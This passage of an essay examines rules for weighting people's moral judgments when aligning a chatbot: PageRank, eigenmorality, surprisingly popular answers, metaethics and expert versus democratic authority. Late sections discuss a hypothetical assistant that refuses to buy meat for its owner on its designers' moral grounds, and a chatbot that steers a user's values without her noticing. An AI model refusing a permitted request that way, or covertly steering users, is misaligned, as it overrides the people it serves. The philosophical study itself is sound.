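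However, the extra weight depends on which story the software happened to show a participant, not on how well the participant judges. In a chain of job recommendations, the person whom others recommend makes the next recommendation, but in MGE the people who compared A with D need not have written A or be especially good at comparing values. A careless participant who judges the story about A and D has more influence on the ranking than a careful one who judges the story about B and A.

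PageRank can also rank a value above one that participants judged wiser. Suppose participants judge two values, D and F, wiser than A. A's score is split between them, so each gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55/2 = 2.51, and A ranks first because participants found two improvements on it instead of one. Splitting the score makes sense for web pages, because a reader can follow only one link at a time, but two values can both be wiser than a third. A also outranks D in the original graph if A has seven incoming arrows instead of three. A then scores 6.95 and D 6.91, even though everyone who compared them preferred D.

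Who wins also depends on the damping factor, d. With three arrows to A, D wins only if d is greater than two-thirds. At d = 0.5, A scores 2.5 and D scores 2.25. The participants' verdicts don't determine which value of d is right.

A ranking of this kind also depends heavily on a few arrows. If a repeat vote removed the arrow from A to D, D would drop from first place to joint last. People who wanted D to win could submit several poor values that D obviously improves on, because each resulting arrow would raise D's score. MGE makes this tactic harder by merging duplicate cards and choosing which stories participants see.

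Passing support along a chain assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that it seems to hold for at least one step. Their evidence is the 89% of participants who found their value's position fair, but nobody asked them to compare the values on either side of it with each other. A better test would use a story about someone moving directly from B to D.

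A simpler rule would choose among the values with no outgoing arrows, since participants judged nothing wiser than these. This would select D in the original graph, and D and F in the graph with both. But a value can lack outgoing arrows because nobody compared it with a better one, so the developer would need to check how often participants had compared it with other values.

### Aaronson's "eigenmorality"

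PageRank would come closer to identifying good judges if people gained standing from each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explores a version of this idea in *Eigenmorality*. He defines a moral person as someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Although this definition sounds circular, a computer can apply it the way PageRank does, by giving everyone equal credit, letting people earn more by cooperating with those who have a lot of it, and repeating this until the scores settle. The final scores are the principal eigenvector of the table showing who cooperated with whom, hence the title.

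Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark tried two weighting rules on computer programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. In "eigenjesus", cooperation never lowers a program's score, and the program that always cooperated ranked first. In "eigenmoses", programs also earn credit for refusing to cooperate with bad ones, and the program that always cooperated scored below the median. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether morality requires punishing wrongdoers, so neither is a neutral measure of who is moral.

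Aaronson's own counterexample is more worrying. In it, 98% of people are kind to each other but cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognize by some trivial feature. The 2% are also kind to each other and mean to everyone else. Both versions rate the 98% as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil. The size of the majority hardly matters. If the groups were 51 and 49 people, the larger one would still get all the credit under eigenjesus, because its members would gain slightly more in every round.

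The novelist and philosopher Rebecca Goldstein imagined a system closer to MGE. In *Plato at the Googleplex*, a Google programmer proposes collecting millions of moral judgments, along with people's judgments of each other's judgments, and trusting the people whom other trustworthy people trust. Plato shows him that choosing between versions of the algorithm already involves moral choices. Aaronson agrees, but replies that Google's rankings are useful even though its engineers needed some prior idea of which pages were important.

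This is a fair reply about search engines, because users soon notice bad results, but it is less reassuring about moral judges, whose mistakes are harder to notice. Aaronson also points out that people link to web pages for many reasons besides raising the pages' rank, so the links contain real information. But if people rated others as trustworthy moral judges only to affect how a chatbot answers questions about abortion, they could decide which answer they wanted and then "trust" whoever agreed with it.

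### Answers that are more popular than expected

All the rules so far work poorly when a minority knows something that most people don't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) designed a rule for this situation in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

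When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them. People who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew why others would get it wrong. On average, people therefore overestimated the share who would say yes, which made no the "surprisingly popular" answer. Asking people how confident they were would not have helped, because both groups were about equally confident.

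Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by treating each vote as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. Everyone knows these figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital. If both possibilities seem equally likely at first, someone who leans towards "yes" should predict 78% "yes" votes, and someone who leans towards "no" should predict 66%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% say "yes", but the average prediction is 73%, so "no" wins. If it is the capital, 90% say "yes" and the average prediction is 77%, so "yes" wins. Every prediction falls between 60% and 90%, so the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted.

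In a test on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and the rule had little chance to overturn the majority. Majorities did especially badly on expensive art, since people know that most artworks are cheap. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect required only about a quarter of the panel to price a work above $30,000.

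According to PsyPost, Seung considers the method democratic because it makes no assumption about who has specialized knowledge, but also elitist in the sense that it tries to identify those who do. Adding it to MGE would be easy, because participants would only have to predict what percentage of others will say the person in the story became wiser. It also works on one question at a time, so participants would not need to judge the same set of stories.

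It could have helped in Peter's house. Suppose seven of the ten residents think an applicant is fine and expect 90% of the house to agree. The three women who notice his sexism expect only 70% to think he is fine, because they know the others have missed it. On average, the residents predict that 84% of the house will think he is fine, but only 70% do, so the women's view wins. Cultural consensus theory would have given the women less weight.

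Suppose instead that the three belong to a strict religious group and object to the applicant because he dances. They know that the others see nothing wrong with dancing, and it doesn't occur to the others that anyone might object. The predictions and votes could be the same, and the three would win again. The rule works in the coin example because everyone knows how people would vote if each answer were correct. In the house, the seven make a bad prediction because they don't know their housemates' religion, and their mistake isn't evidence about whether dancing is wrong.

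Disputed moral questions are likely to produce many such errors. Suppose 55% of participants think that "Faith-anchored personal growth" is wiser than "Religious Adherence", but they predict on average that 65% will. The rule would overturn the majority because participants underestimated how traditional other Americans are. Prelec and colleagues say that the method can handle questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as those about artistic merit, but the questions in their experiments all had answers they could check. They also warn that people could make an answer win by deliberately predicting too few votes for it, and suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this.

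The surprisingly popular rule might therefore be more useful for choosing which arrows to examine than for deciding them. If far fewer people approve a story than participants predicted, the developer could ask those who rejected it what they noticed. They might describe a fact about children that the others overlooked, or a conviction that the others already know about and reject.

Each rule replaces the question of who the experts are with other assumptions, which the developer must be able to defend before using it.

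| Rule | What participants provide | What the developer must know or assume in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | A yes or no from each judge | How often each judge is right, and that judges make their mistakes independently |
| Cultural consensus theory | Answers to many of the same questions | That judges do no worse than guessing, answer independently, and draw on one shared body of knowledge |
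| PageRank | Verdicts on pairs of values | That "wiser than" carries over along a chain of arrows, that splitting a value's score between its improvements makes sense, and how large the damping factor should be |
| Eigenmorality | Cooperation with other people, or ratings of them | That the largest group of people who approve of each other deserves its standing, and whether to reward people for shunning wrongdoers |
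| Surprisingly popular answers | A verdict and a prediction of other people's verdicts | That people know how others would vote if each answer were correct, so that surprises reflect evidence and not mistakes about public opinion |

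## Whether weighting judges requires a theory of moral knowledge

A developer who weights moral verdicts by the judges' accuracy, or by knowledge the judges are supposed to share, has assumed something about what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Philosophers call this subject metaethics, as distinct from moral theory, which is about which actions are right. Two utilitarians can agree about every action and still disagree about whether utilitarianism would be true if nobody believed it.

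### What would make someone a better judge

Hyun (2017), in *Essays on Moral Realism*, defines moral realism as three claims: moral judgments are beliefs that aim to describe the world, some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Whether something is square is independent of attitudes in this way, but whether a joke is funny depends partly on whether people tend to laugh at it. For a realist, a better judge is someone whose beliefs match the moral facts more often. All the rules based on accuracy therefore make sense in principle, because an ethicist is right about abortion at some rate, even if nobody knows what it is.

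Finding the correct weights is difficult because, as McGrath points out, moral judgments lack an independent check. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that requiring such a check would rule out too much knowledge, as Cosker-Rowland (2019) explains in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*. Some pastors believe that the earth is at most 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older. Fossils can't serve as an independent check against them, yet we surely know that they are wrong. Cosker-Rowland replies that the biologists' view explains the same fossils without a supernatural being, and that almost everyone prefers the simpler theory when other things are equal. That preference settles the age of the earth but doesn't help a developer choose between "Igniting Curiosity" and "Inspiring Discipline", since accepting either card doesn't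 require believing in an extra kind of thing. A realist can consistently think that correct weights exist and that nobody can find them.

Constructivists think that moral truths exist only because they follow from commitments people have as agents. On Christine Korsgaard's version, being an agent commits a person to Kant's categorical imperative, so the answers to moral questions are the same for everyone. A better judge is then someone whose answers come closer to those that good reasoning from these commitments would yield. Weighting judges by accuracy still makes sense on this view, and having time, information and freedom from bias would be natural signs of accuracy.

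Other constructivists think that people's commitments differ, and that the moral truth differs with them. A judge's accuracy would then depend on whose commitments she is considering. She might be good at working out what a Christian's commitments imply and bad at doing the same for an atheist. The developer would need separate weights for each kind of user, and in the abortion scenario the weights might favor participants who share the girl's faith.

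Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproving of something or accepting a norm. Ayer's early version, emotivism, leaves nothing for a judge to be accurate about, so a log-odds weight would be meaningless. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn allow people to call moral judgments true, because they think that calling a judgment true is just another way of making it. An expressivist developer can therefore say that an ethicist is right 80% of the time, but the figure expresses the developer's own moral attitudes. A better judge is someone whose attitudes the developer endorses as better formed, perhaps because the judge is calm and well informed. The expressivist Allan Gibbard thinks that if someone else finds a norm credible under good conditions, this counts in favor of accepting it.

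For a cultural relativist, a better judge is someone who knows the community's standards better. Cultural consensus theory suits this view because it estimates which answers are correct within a culture. Its test for a single shared body of knowledge would help determine whether 500 Americans belong to one moral community. If they form two communities, neither can be judged mistaken by the other's standards, and the developer should draw two graphs instead of giving one group more weight. The surprisingly popular rule is harder for a relativist to justify. If the community's standards are whatever most members accept, the majority can't be wrong about them. The rule makes more sense if members share principles that many of them misapply.

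PageRank passes support along chains of judgments that one value is wiser than another, which is risky if moral truth depends on a person's commitments or culture. The people who judged value A wiser than B may have different commitments from those who judged D wiser than A, in which case the chain would treat two different standards as one.

Realist and relativist views can imply opposite rankings of the same judges. In a society where nearly everyone accepts slavery, the lone abolitionist is the best judge on a realist view and the worst on the simplest relativist view. The developer of a chatbot for that society would have to decide which view to act on.

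### McGrath's puzzle for realists

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath treats the unease many people feel about moral deference as evidence about metaethics. If there are moral facts that are neither obvious nor unknowable, some people should be better than others at discovering them. Relying on these people should then seem as ordinary as asking a geographer where Tartu is, but it seems odd. An emotivist can explain this easily, because emotivism holds that there are no moral facts for an expert to report.

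Hyun presents the argument as a comparison between theories. If one theory explains a fact and its rival does not, the fact supports the first. The argument therefore depends on people feeling uneasy about deference, whether or not they are right to feel that way.

Hyun adds that the puzzle threatens realism in a second way. David Brink argues that realism best explains how people ordinarily think about morality, since they argue as if there were right answers and worry about getting them wrong. But people are also ordinarily reluctant to let someone else settle a moral question for them, and realism seems to make this reluctance hard to explain.

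The realist reply McGrath finds most promising is that people want to understand why an action is right as well as know that it is. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira (2015) doubt that this reply covers every case. If a neurosurgeon will erase your memory of your reasoning as soon as you decide, then whether or not you defer, you will end up without that understanding. Deferring still seems suspicious to them.

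Davia and Palmira offer a different explanation. To isolate pure moral deference, McGrath sets aside advisers who know more of the relevant facts, are less biased, or are sober when the other person is drunk. Davia and Palmira argue that the remaining advisers are no better placed than the person asking. It is unreasonable to replace your own view entirely with an equal's on any subject. Even the philosophers who give the most weight to disagreement recommend only meeting halfway or suspending judgment.

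This would let a developer base weights on knowledge and freedom from bias without any theory of moral facts, but the argument does not establish it. The argument depends on what someone using the puzzle against realism has to concede, and Davia and Palmira do not deny that moral experts exist. Some realists think there are moral facts that do not reduce to other kinds of facts, and one person might be better than another at detecting these even if they are equal in every other way. The women in Peter's house noticed sexism that he missed, and it is hard to attribute this to their being better informed about the applicants or more sober.

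The puzzle is also a problem for views other than realism. Davia and Palmira point out that Korsgaard faces it, because she thinks moral questions have the same answers whoever asks them.

Hyun argues that the emotivist explanation predicts too much unease. Suppose a drunk person has offended a friend with a joke and asks the designated driver whether to apologize. If moral judgments can't be true, the driver's answer is no more useful than a moral expert's, yet people don't find this kind of deference troubling. Hyun suggests that realists can explain people's discomfort with pure moral deference by saying that it is unfair and bad for society, which resembles Fileva's idea that working out moral answers is everyone's job.

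The unease has so many possible explanations that it is weak evidence for any one of them. According to Hyun, McGrath has speculated that it might be common only in the relatively secular West. A developer shouldn't conclude from the unease that no participant judges better than another.

### Whether an expert needs a moral theory

A developer who sides with the realists still has to say what a moral expert knows. Cholbi argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that expertise consists partly in knowing the correct moral theory. On his view, if utilitarianism is true, a moral expert has to be a utilitarian and give utilitarian reasons for her advice.

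Cholbi is replying to Dien Ho, who compares ethics with physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, but we still regard physicists as experts. Ho thinks that moral experts can likewise do without an agreed theory. Cholbi answers that physicists can put off their dispute because both theories fit the observations. In ethics, the equivalent of observations is judgments about particular cases, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life, and people consult an expert because they disagree about these. A moral theory also has to explain why an action is permissible, whereas a scientific theory may only need to predict correctly.

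This argument is persuasive about dilemmas where people's intuitions conflict, but less so about expertise in general. The women in Peter's house could recognize sexism without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. Cholbi accepts that expertise can be limited to one area and that most people already know a good deal about simple moral matters. He sometimes writes of "theory-like considerations". If an explanation of why a remark was demeaning counts as one, the claim is easier to accept but less surprising.

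Cholbi thinks non-experts can test an adviser without knowing which moral theory is correct. They should distrust an adviser who contradicts herself, can't say why she treats two similar cases differently, or can't answer simple objections. But Cholbi thinks these tests probably don't settle which theory is true, because a good utilitarian and a good Kantian could both pass. A developer could use the tests to exclude some judges, but would need a view about moral theory to choose between the utilitarian and the Kantian.

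Even a test of whether judges can explain their verdicts favors some accounts of moral knowledge over others. Particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that moral knowledge consists of principles and think that a consideration that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another. If they are right, the wisest judge might be unable to give a general reason for any of her verdicts, and so might fail the test. Cholbi concludes that other people would find it hard to know how far to trust her.

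### "What was really important"

Klingefjord and colleagues designed MGE hoping to avoid these choices, and they say that their definition of wisdom needs no final justification. This is largely right as a claim about moral theories. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both read the astronomy story and agree that the narrator became wiser.

But on their definition, a value can be wiser because it "clarified what was really important" about the earlier one. This implies that a person can hold a value and be partly wrong about what matters in it. Whether every view of ethics can accept this depends on what "important" means.

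It could mean important to that person. The paper often reads this way, as when it says that people's values change as they better understand "what's important to them". People can misjudge what they care about on every view above. But the arrow then represents a fact about the narrator's psychology. The astronomy narrator had misjudged how best to grow, but a father who values discipline for its own sake, and is clear about this, has made no such mistake. The arrow therefore gives a chatbot no reason to steer him towards curiosity, and the developer could use it only for users who resemble the narrator.

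Alternatively, it could mean important for anyone in that situation. This is closer to how the procedure uses arrows, because the winning value for a context shapes the response to every user in that context. On this reading, the father can be clear about his values and still be mistaken. Realists and Korsgaard can say that he is mistaken, relativists can say so if he departs from his community's standards, and later expressivists can say so as an expression of their own attitudes. But someone who thinks each person's considered values are right for that person can't say that he is clear about his values and mistaken.

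MGE can be neutral between utilitarians and Kantians without being neutral about metaethics, because it assumes that values can be mistaken. That assumption is modest, since hardly anyone thinks that a slave trader's values were right for him. But a developer who relies on it should say so, especially when the disputed value belongs to the user.

### A grammar for values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by all three designers of MGE, later made a broader claim of the same kind. It proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which specify how values are structured and relate to each other, but not which values people should hold. The paper compares these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves speakers free to say what they like.

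The paper contrasts thick models with preference lists and written principles. A preference list records that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. Written principles, such as the constitutions some companies use to train models, can include reasons but do not commit anyone to a view of what values are. Edelman and colleagues imagine a model that is told to be helpful and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts. The instruction doesn't determine which, so the model falls back on patterns in its training data. If they are right, leaving the nature of values open doesn't keep a system neutral, because those patterns then shape its choices in ways nobody can inspect.

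Edelman and colleagues claim to be neutral about the content of values, but they openly take a position on the form and function of values. They compare this position with the metaethical frameworks that philosophers distinguish from theories such as utilitarianism. So they would presumably accept that their method needs some theory of values.

It is less clear that the content stays open. A grammar doesn't determine which of two sentences is true, but MGE ranks values. Edelman and colleagues could reply that the participants do the ranking and the method only collects their answers. Yet they want models that distinguish progress from arbitrary change, and give the rejection of slavery as an example of progress. They concede that protecting people from harmful changes in their values requires taking a stance on which values are "better".

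"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" uses theories that judge an improvement from the perspective of the person who holds the value or of the moral community. These perspectives can conflict. The woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card believed that she had grown, but another card ranked above hers in the graph. The general theory doesn't determine whose perspective should take priority. MGE follows the majority, which for anyone in the minority amounts to a judgment about which values are wiser.

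### People who think scripture or tradition settles the matter

Someone who believes God has revealed what is right has a clear idea of a better judge, a person who interprets the revelation more accurately. They might want religious scholars' verdicts to count for more and see no reason to count an atheist's at all. They could still take part in MGE, as the woman in the transcript did, but several of its steps would not fit their view.

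In the interview, when a participant states a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable. Many believers could answer this happily, because they think God's commands are good for people. But someone who thinks an action is right simply because God commands it will think the question has the order backwards. Edelman and colleagues report that people who began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" went on to mention helping the girl consult trusted mentors or connect her choice to her own faith and conscience. The participants may really have cared about these things. However, an atheist could endorse both, so neither retains the original claim that the Bible settles the question.

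The format doesn't strictly require this. A card could list attention to what God has commanded, as long as the person values obedience for its own sake and not as a way to avoid punishment. "Religious Adherence" is close to such a card.

The stories are a greater obstacle, because the researchers deliberately leave out shifts in focus, in which someone starts to care about a different good. Religious conversion is often such a shift. A man who used to live for his career and now lives for God may say that he was wrong about what mattered, but this change can't get an arrow in MGE. The rule is even-handed in that it also excludes a sudden loss of faith. Still, a believer might reasonably complain that it leaves out what they consider the wisest and most important change a person can make.

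People who defer to tradition may object to the idea of improvement itself. If a practice deserves respect because many generations have tested it, the approval of 15 people who have just read a story is a poor reason to abandon it. Traditionalists could accept arrows that show how to apply the tradition to new cases, such as a child who spends all day at a computer, but they would have less reason to accept an arrow that leads away from it.

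Believers and traditionalists could not accept the graph as a record of what is wiser, so they would have to accept it as a way of living with people who disagree. This does not show that they are right, or that a developer should give them a veto.

### Equal weights as a claim or a compromise

Counting everyone equally may not avoid these disputes, because it can mean two different things. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) asks how an AI system should decide when the people it affects disagree about morality, and distinguishes three kinds of answer. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who thinks what. The other two use people's views. An epistemic solution treats them as evidence about the moral truth, while a compromise solution uses them to find a result that is fair or acceptable to the people who hold them.

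The last two have familiar non-moral counterparts. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence, and anyone who knows it is closed can ignore Alice's. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkeling, neither is mistaken, and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because it isn't obvious which of these it resembles.

Using equal weights as an epistemic solution presupposes that participants are equally reliable, or at least that nobody can tell who is more reliable. Sherman's objections to treating everyone as an equally good judge apply to this assumption. But equal weights can also be a compromise, which requires no assumption about reliability. Someone who thinks that half the participants are hopeless judges could still accept equal weights as fair.

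Klingefjord and colleagues want both. Looking for the wisest values is an epistemic aim, but they also want people to regard the result as legitimate. The two aims recommend different procedures:

- A developer looking for the truth should discard careless verdicts. One looking for a fair compromise has less reason to, because a careless participant may still have to live with the chatbot.
- A fair compromise should include everyone the chatbot affects, which for a widely used product means far more than Americans. A search for the truth could use a small group if its members judged well.
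- PageRank's uneven weights might be tolerable if they led to wiser values, but they are an odd way to be fair.

The two kinds of solution can also lead to different recommendations from the same votes. Suppose 60% of participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and a developer crudely treats this as a 60% chance that they are right. Suppose too that wrongly recommending curiosity would do 10 units of harm, because a child might fall far behind, and wrongly recommending discipline would do 4. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 10 = 4 for recommending curiosity and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for recommending discipline. An epistemic solution that accounts for the stakes would therefore select discipline, even though curiosity wins the majority vote.

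A developer who has no view about metaethics may still make a moral assumption by choosing compromise. Robinson notes that compromise may be the only kind of solution that makes sense if there are no moral facts, but she rejects, as a general rule, the argument that we should prefer it because it doesn't assume that there are any. People who disagree about a moral question may also disagree about how to settle it, and a claim about the right way to settle it may be a moral claim too. For example, a developer who puts a rule about seatbelts to a vote need not know whether the rule is right, but has assumed that voting is the right way to decide. Someone who thinks that revelation or experts should settle the matter might deny this.

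Robinson therefore recommends choosing whichever method carries the least moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and how bad it would be. Which method that is depends on the information available. A compromise about healthcare based on people's Amazon purchases could be riskier than an epistemic method based on the views of moral philosophers, but better information about what people want could make the compromise less risky. Robinson admits that identifying and weighing these risks raises many unanswered questions. One difficulty is that deciding how bad a mistake would be itself requires a moral judgment.

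The advice is still useful because a developer can often check whether the choice of method matters by redrawing the graph under each one, and separately for religious and secular participants. If the same value ranks highest every time, the developer can use it without deciding which view of ethics is correct. Otherwise, the developer has to choose a method and should tell users which one and why.

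## Whether knowing better would justify having more say

Suppose the developer has solved the credentials problem and knows which 50 of the 500 participants are right about disputed questions 80% of the time, while the others are right 60% of the time. The log-odds rule would give each of the 50 about 3.4 times as much weight as each of the others. This would probably make the moral graph more accurate. But the other 450 could still ask why these people should have more influence over a chatbot that everyone uses, and it may not be enough to answer that they are right more often.

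### Being correct and being the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to anyone who does so is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian, for example, may know exactly what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to order for you.

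Estlund holds that nobody has legitimate authority over other people unless all qualified points of view can accept the justification for it. Crazy or vicious views don't count as qualified. He thinks giving wiser people more power still fails this test, because whichever group is proposed, some qualified people could doubt that it is wiser. For example, the woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card could, without being crazy or vicious, doubt that secular ethicists are good judges of abortion.

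This differs from the credentials problem. A developer might have good evidence that the 50 judge better, but if that evidence depends on moral claims this woman rejects, it gives her no reason to accept their authority.

Giving everyone an equal vote avoids comparing people. However, a coin toss also treats everyone equally, so equality can't be the whole case for voting. Estlund thinks people who discuss a question and then vote tend to do better than chance, and that all qualified points of view can accept this. Participants in MGE vote but don't discuss the question with each other, so a developer who borrowed this argument would need some other reason to think the verdicts are better than a coin toss.

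Whether giving experts more power passes Estlund's test depends largely on who counts as qualified. It might pass if the standard excludes people who doubt well-supported claims of expertise. If the standard excludes almost nobody, majority rule might fail too, because someone who thinks scripture settles moral questions can object to putting them to a vote. Estlund accepts that his requirement must itself be acceptable to all qualified points of view, but this doesn't answer people who disagree with him about which points of view are qualified.

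### Mill's extra votes

John Stuart Mill, who thought that only people familiar with two pleasures could judge between them, also thought that better-educated people should have more votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argues that nearly every adult, including women, should have a vote, because people left out of public decisions have good reason to feel insulted. But he thought that only an unusual kind of fool would be offended that someone else's opinion counted for more. If two people run a business together and one knows more about it, he argues, justice doesn't require them to treat their opinions as equally valuable.

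Two years earlier, Mill had suggested giving an unskilled laborer one vote, a skilled laborer two, a foreman perhaps three, and a lawyer, doctor or clergyman five or six. He rejected extra votes for wealth, and wanted even the poorest people to be able to earn extra votes by passing an exam. He also insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. Britain had a similar system on a small scale, giving some university graduates a second vote until Parliament abolished it in 1948.

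Mill's limit is weaker than it looks. If 50 of the 500 participants had six votes each and the rest had one, the 50 would have 300 votes against 450, so they couldn't win alone. But they would need only 76 of the others to join them, so 126 people could outvote 374.

Estlund's main objection to Mill's scheme is that educated people may also share a trait that makes them judge worse. Educated people in Mill's Britain were mostly rich men, who might well have known more about economics and still have been bad judges of what factory workers were owed. A government could adjust the votes for class and sex, but educated people may share other biases that nobody has noticed. This objection seems even stronger for moral questions. A lawyer's education at least teaches some of what a legislator needs to know, whereas a doctorate in ethics is only weak evidence that someone judges disputed moral questions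 well.

### A right to competent decisions

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives people more political power because they know more, while trying to avoid Estlund's fallacy. He starts with a defendant whose jury ignored the evidence, or convicted him out of dislike. The defendant can reasonably object to the verdict even if every juror had an equal vote. Brennan thinks people likewise have a right not to have an incompetent electorate impose important decisions on them.

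On this argument, incompetent people may not exercise power over others, which is easier to defend than the claim that experts may rule because they know more. A user of the chatbot could fairly complain if someone who clicked "yes" without reading the story had influenced the advice she received. The argument therefore gives good support to screening out careless participants. But nobody has a right to the best possible jury, so it gives much less support to tripling the weight of 50 good judges when the other 450 are competent.

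Brennan has also defended a method that gives nobody extra votes. Everyone answers questions about their preferences, their background and some basic political facts. Statisticians then estimate what a population with the same mix of ages, incomes and so on would have preferred if everyone had known the facts.

A developer could try this with the astronomy story, using a quiz about how quickly children fall behind in mathematics when they stop practicing. Suppose half the participants do well, and 45% of that half approve the move to curiosity, compared with 70% of the other half. The raw result is 57.5% in favor, but if the two halves are otherwise alike, the adjusted result is 45% and the arrow disappears.

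This partly answers the worry about educated people's biases, because each demographic group keeps its share of influence. But it assumes that knowing the facts explains the difference. Parents who know a lot about falling behind in mathematics may already have been anxious about grades, and the adjustment would then spread their anxiety to everyone else. Whoever writes the quiz also has a good deal of power, since a quiz about how often children lose interest in subjects they are forced to practice might move the result the other way.

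### Authority that comes from an office

Ethics committees seem to be a counterexample to Estlund's view, because a hospital committee can stop a researcher's experiment and hardly anyone calls this illegitimate. Dowding explains their power by distinguishing two kinds of authority. Content authority comes from knowing more about a subject, as when people believe an engineer about a bridge. Governance authority comes from someone's position in an institution, and people can have reason to accept it simply because somebody has to coordinate decisions.

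On Dowding's view, ethics committees have governance authority. They apply rules set by law and their institutions, much as building inspectors do, and researchers can usually appeal. Their members need to know about medicine, law and past decisions, but nobody has to believe they see moral truths that others miss. The rules for a British committee on animal experiments reflect the same priorities. Eight of its 12 members must be doctors or vets and at least one must be a lawyer, but it need not include a philosopher.

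A company could set up a committee like this and let it block a release without claiming that its members are morally wiser than the public. This would avoid Estlund's objection to experts, but the company would still have to explain where the committee's authority comes from. A government committee gets its authority from a legislature that voters can replace, while a company's committee gets it from the company, which can usually dismiss it. Dowding's account therefore better explains why a committee's decisions might bind the company's staff than why users should accept them.

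### An assistant that won't buy meat

Political philosophers mostly write about governments, which can imprison people. It is less obvious that a chatbot has power over anyone. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting experts or their theories determine an AI system's values (epistocratic methods) with letting the people affected determine them (democratic methods). They consider whether democratic methods have better results, and whether experts would wrong people by deciding for them even if the results were good.

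Democratic methods might have better results because people know what is good for them, or because large groups are often right. But experts can vote too. If 15 ethicists judged independently and were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of 101 members of the public who were each right 60% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that those who defend democracy this way often say people should vote because nobody knows whether moral questions have right answers, but a vote can only be reliable if they do.

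The objection to letting experts decide, however good the results, depends on coercion. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that won't buy meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. If the owner can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, the designers haven't coerced anyone, any more than a supermarket does by selling only vegan food. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the designers have coerced people. To show that this objection favors democratic methods, someone would have to argue that such coercion can happen, that it would be unjustified, that a vote could justify it, and that experts couldn't otherwise justify or prevent it.

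Each step is open to doubt. A vote needs rules, and people who reject the rules have no reason to accept the result. If the process includes only what everyone can agree on, it may produce too little to guide a chatbot. Experts might also prevent coercion by making sure people can always choose between assistants with different values.

Experts could also justify their choice with a rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They give each moral theory a probability, multiply it by how good or bad an action is under that theory, and add the results. If they are 70% confident in a theory that gives buying meat a value of 1, and 30% confident in one that gives it −10, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. Not buying it scores 0, so the assistant should refuse. An owner who disputes the 30% or the −10 is unlikely to be satisfied by this justification.

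Imposing values could also be wrong without coercion. The Christian girl in the abortion scenario can ask someone else, but she has no reason to if she doesn't notice that the chatbot is steering her. Competition between companies protects people who know which values they are getting, and most chatbot users probably don't.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in a 2025 paper that current methods give people no good reason to accept an AI system's answers to controversial moral questions. They consider collecting moral judgments from a crowd, training a model on human ratings of its responses, and training it on written principles. In their view, none of these gives people good epistemic reasons (reasons to think the answers are correct) or good political reasons (reasons to accept the answers even if they think them wrong). For instance, a parent who dislikes a chatbot's advice about homework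 gets no good reason of either kind from learning that paid raters preferred it.

Steingrüber and Baum reply that Schuster and Kilov have misunderstood what these techniques are for. The techniques put values into a system and are compatible with any way of choosing those values. A company could ask philosophers to write its principles or ask the public to vote on them.

This is correct about the techniques, but it doesn't justify the way companies often use them. If a company hires raters without first deciding whose values the model should follow, its choice of raters decides that. MGE does better here because its designers openly asked how to combine people's values before training anything. It gives a parent some political reason to accept the result, since 500 people had equal access to the process, though not a very strong one if the parent lives in Kenya.

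### Giving some people more say without calling it weighting

A process with equal votes can still give some people far more influence than others. According to *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral*, an August 2026 paper about polling people on moral dilemmas to train an AI system, before anyone votes, developers decide which features of a situation to include, which voters to sample, and how to frame the questions.

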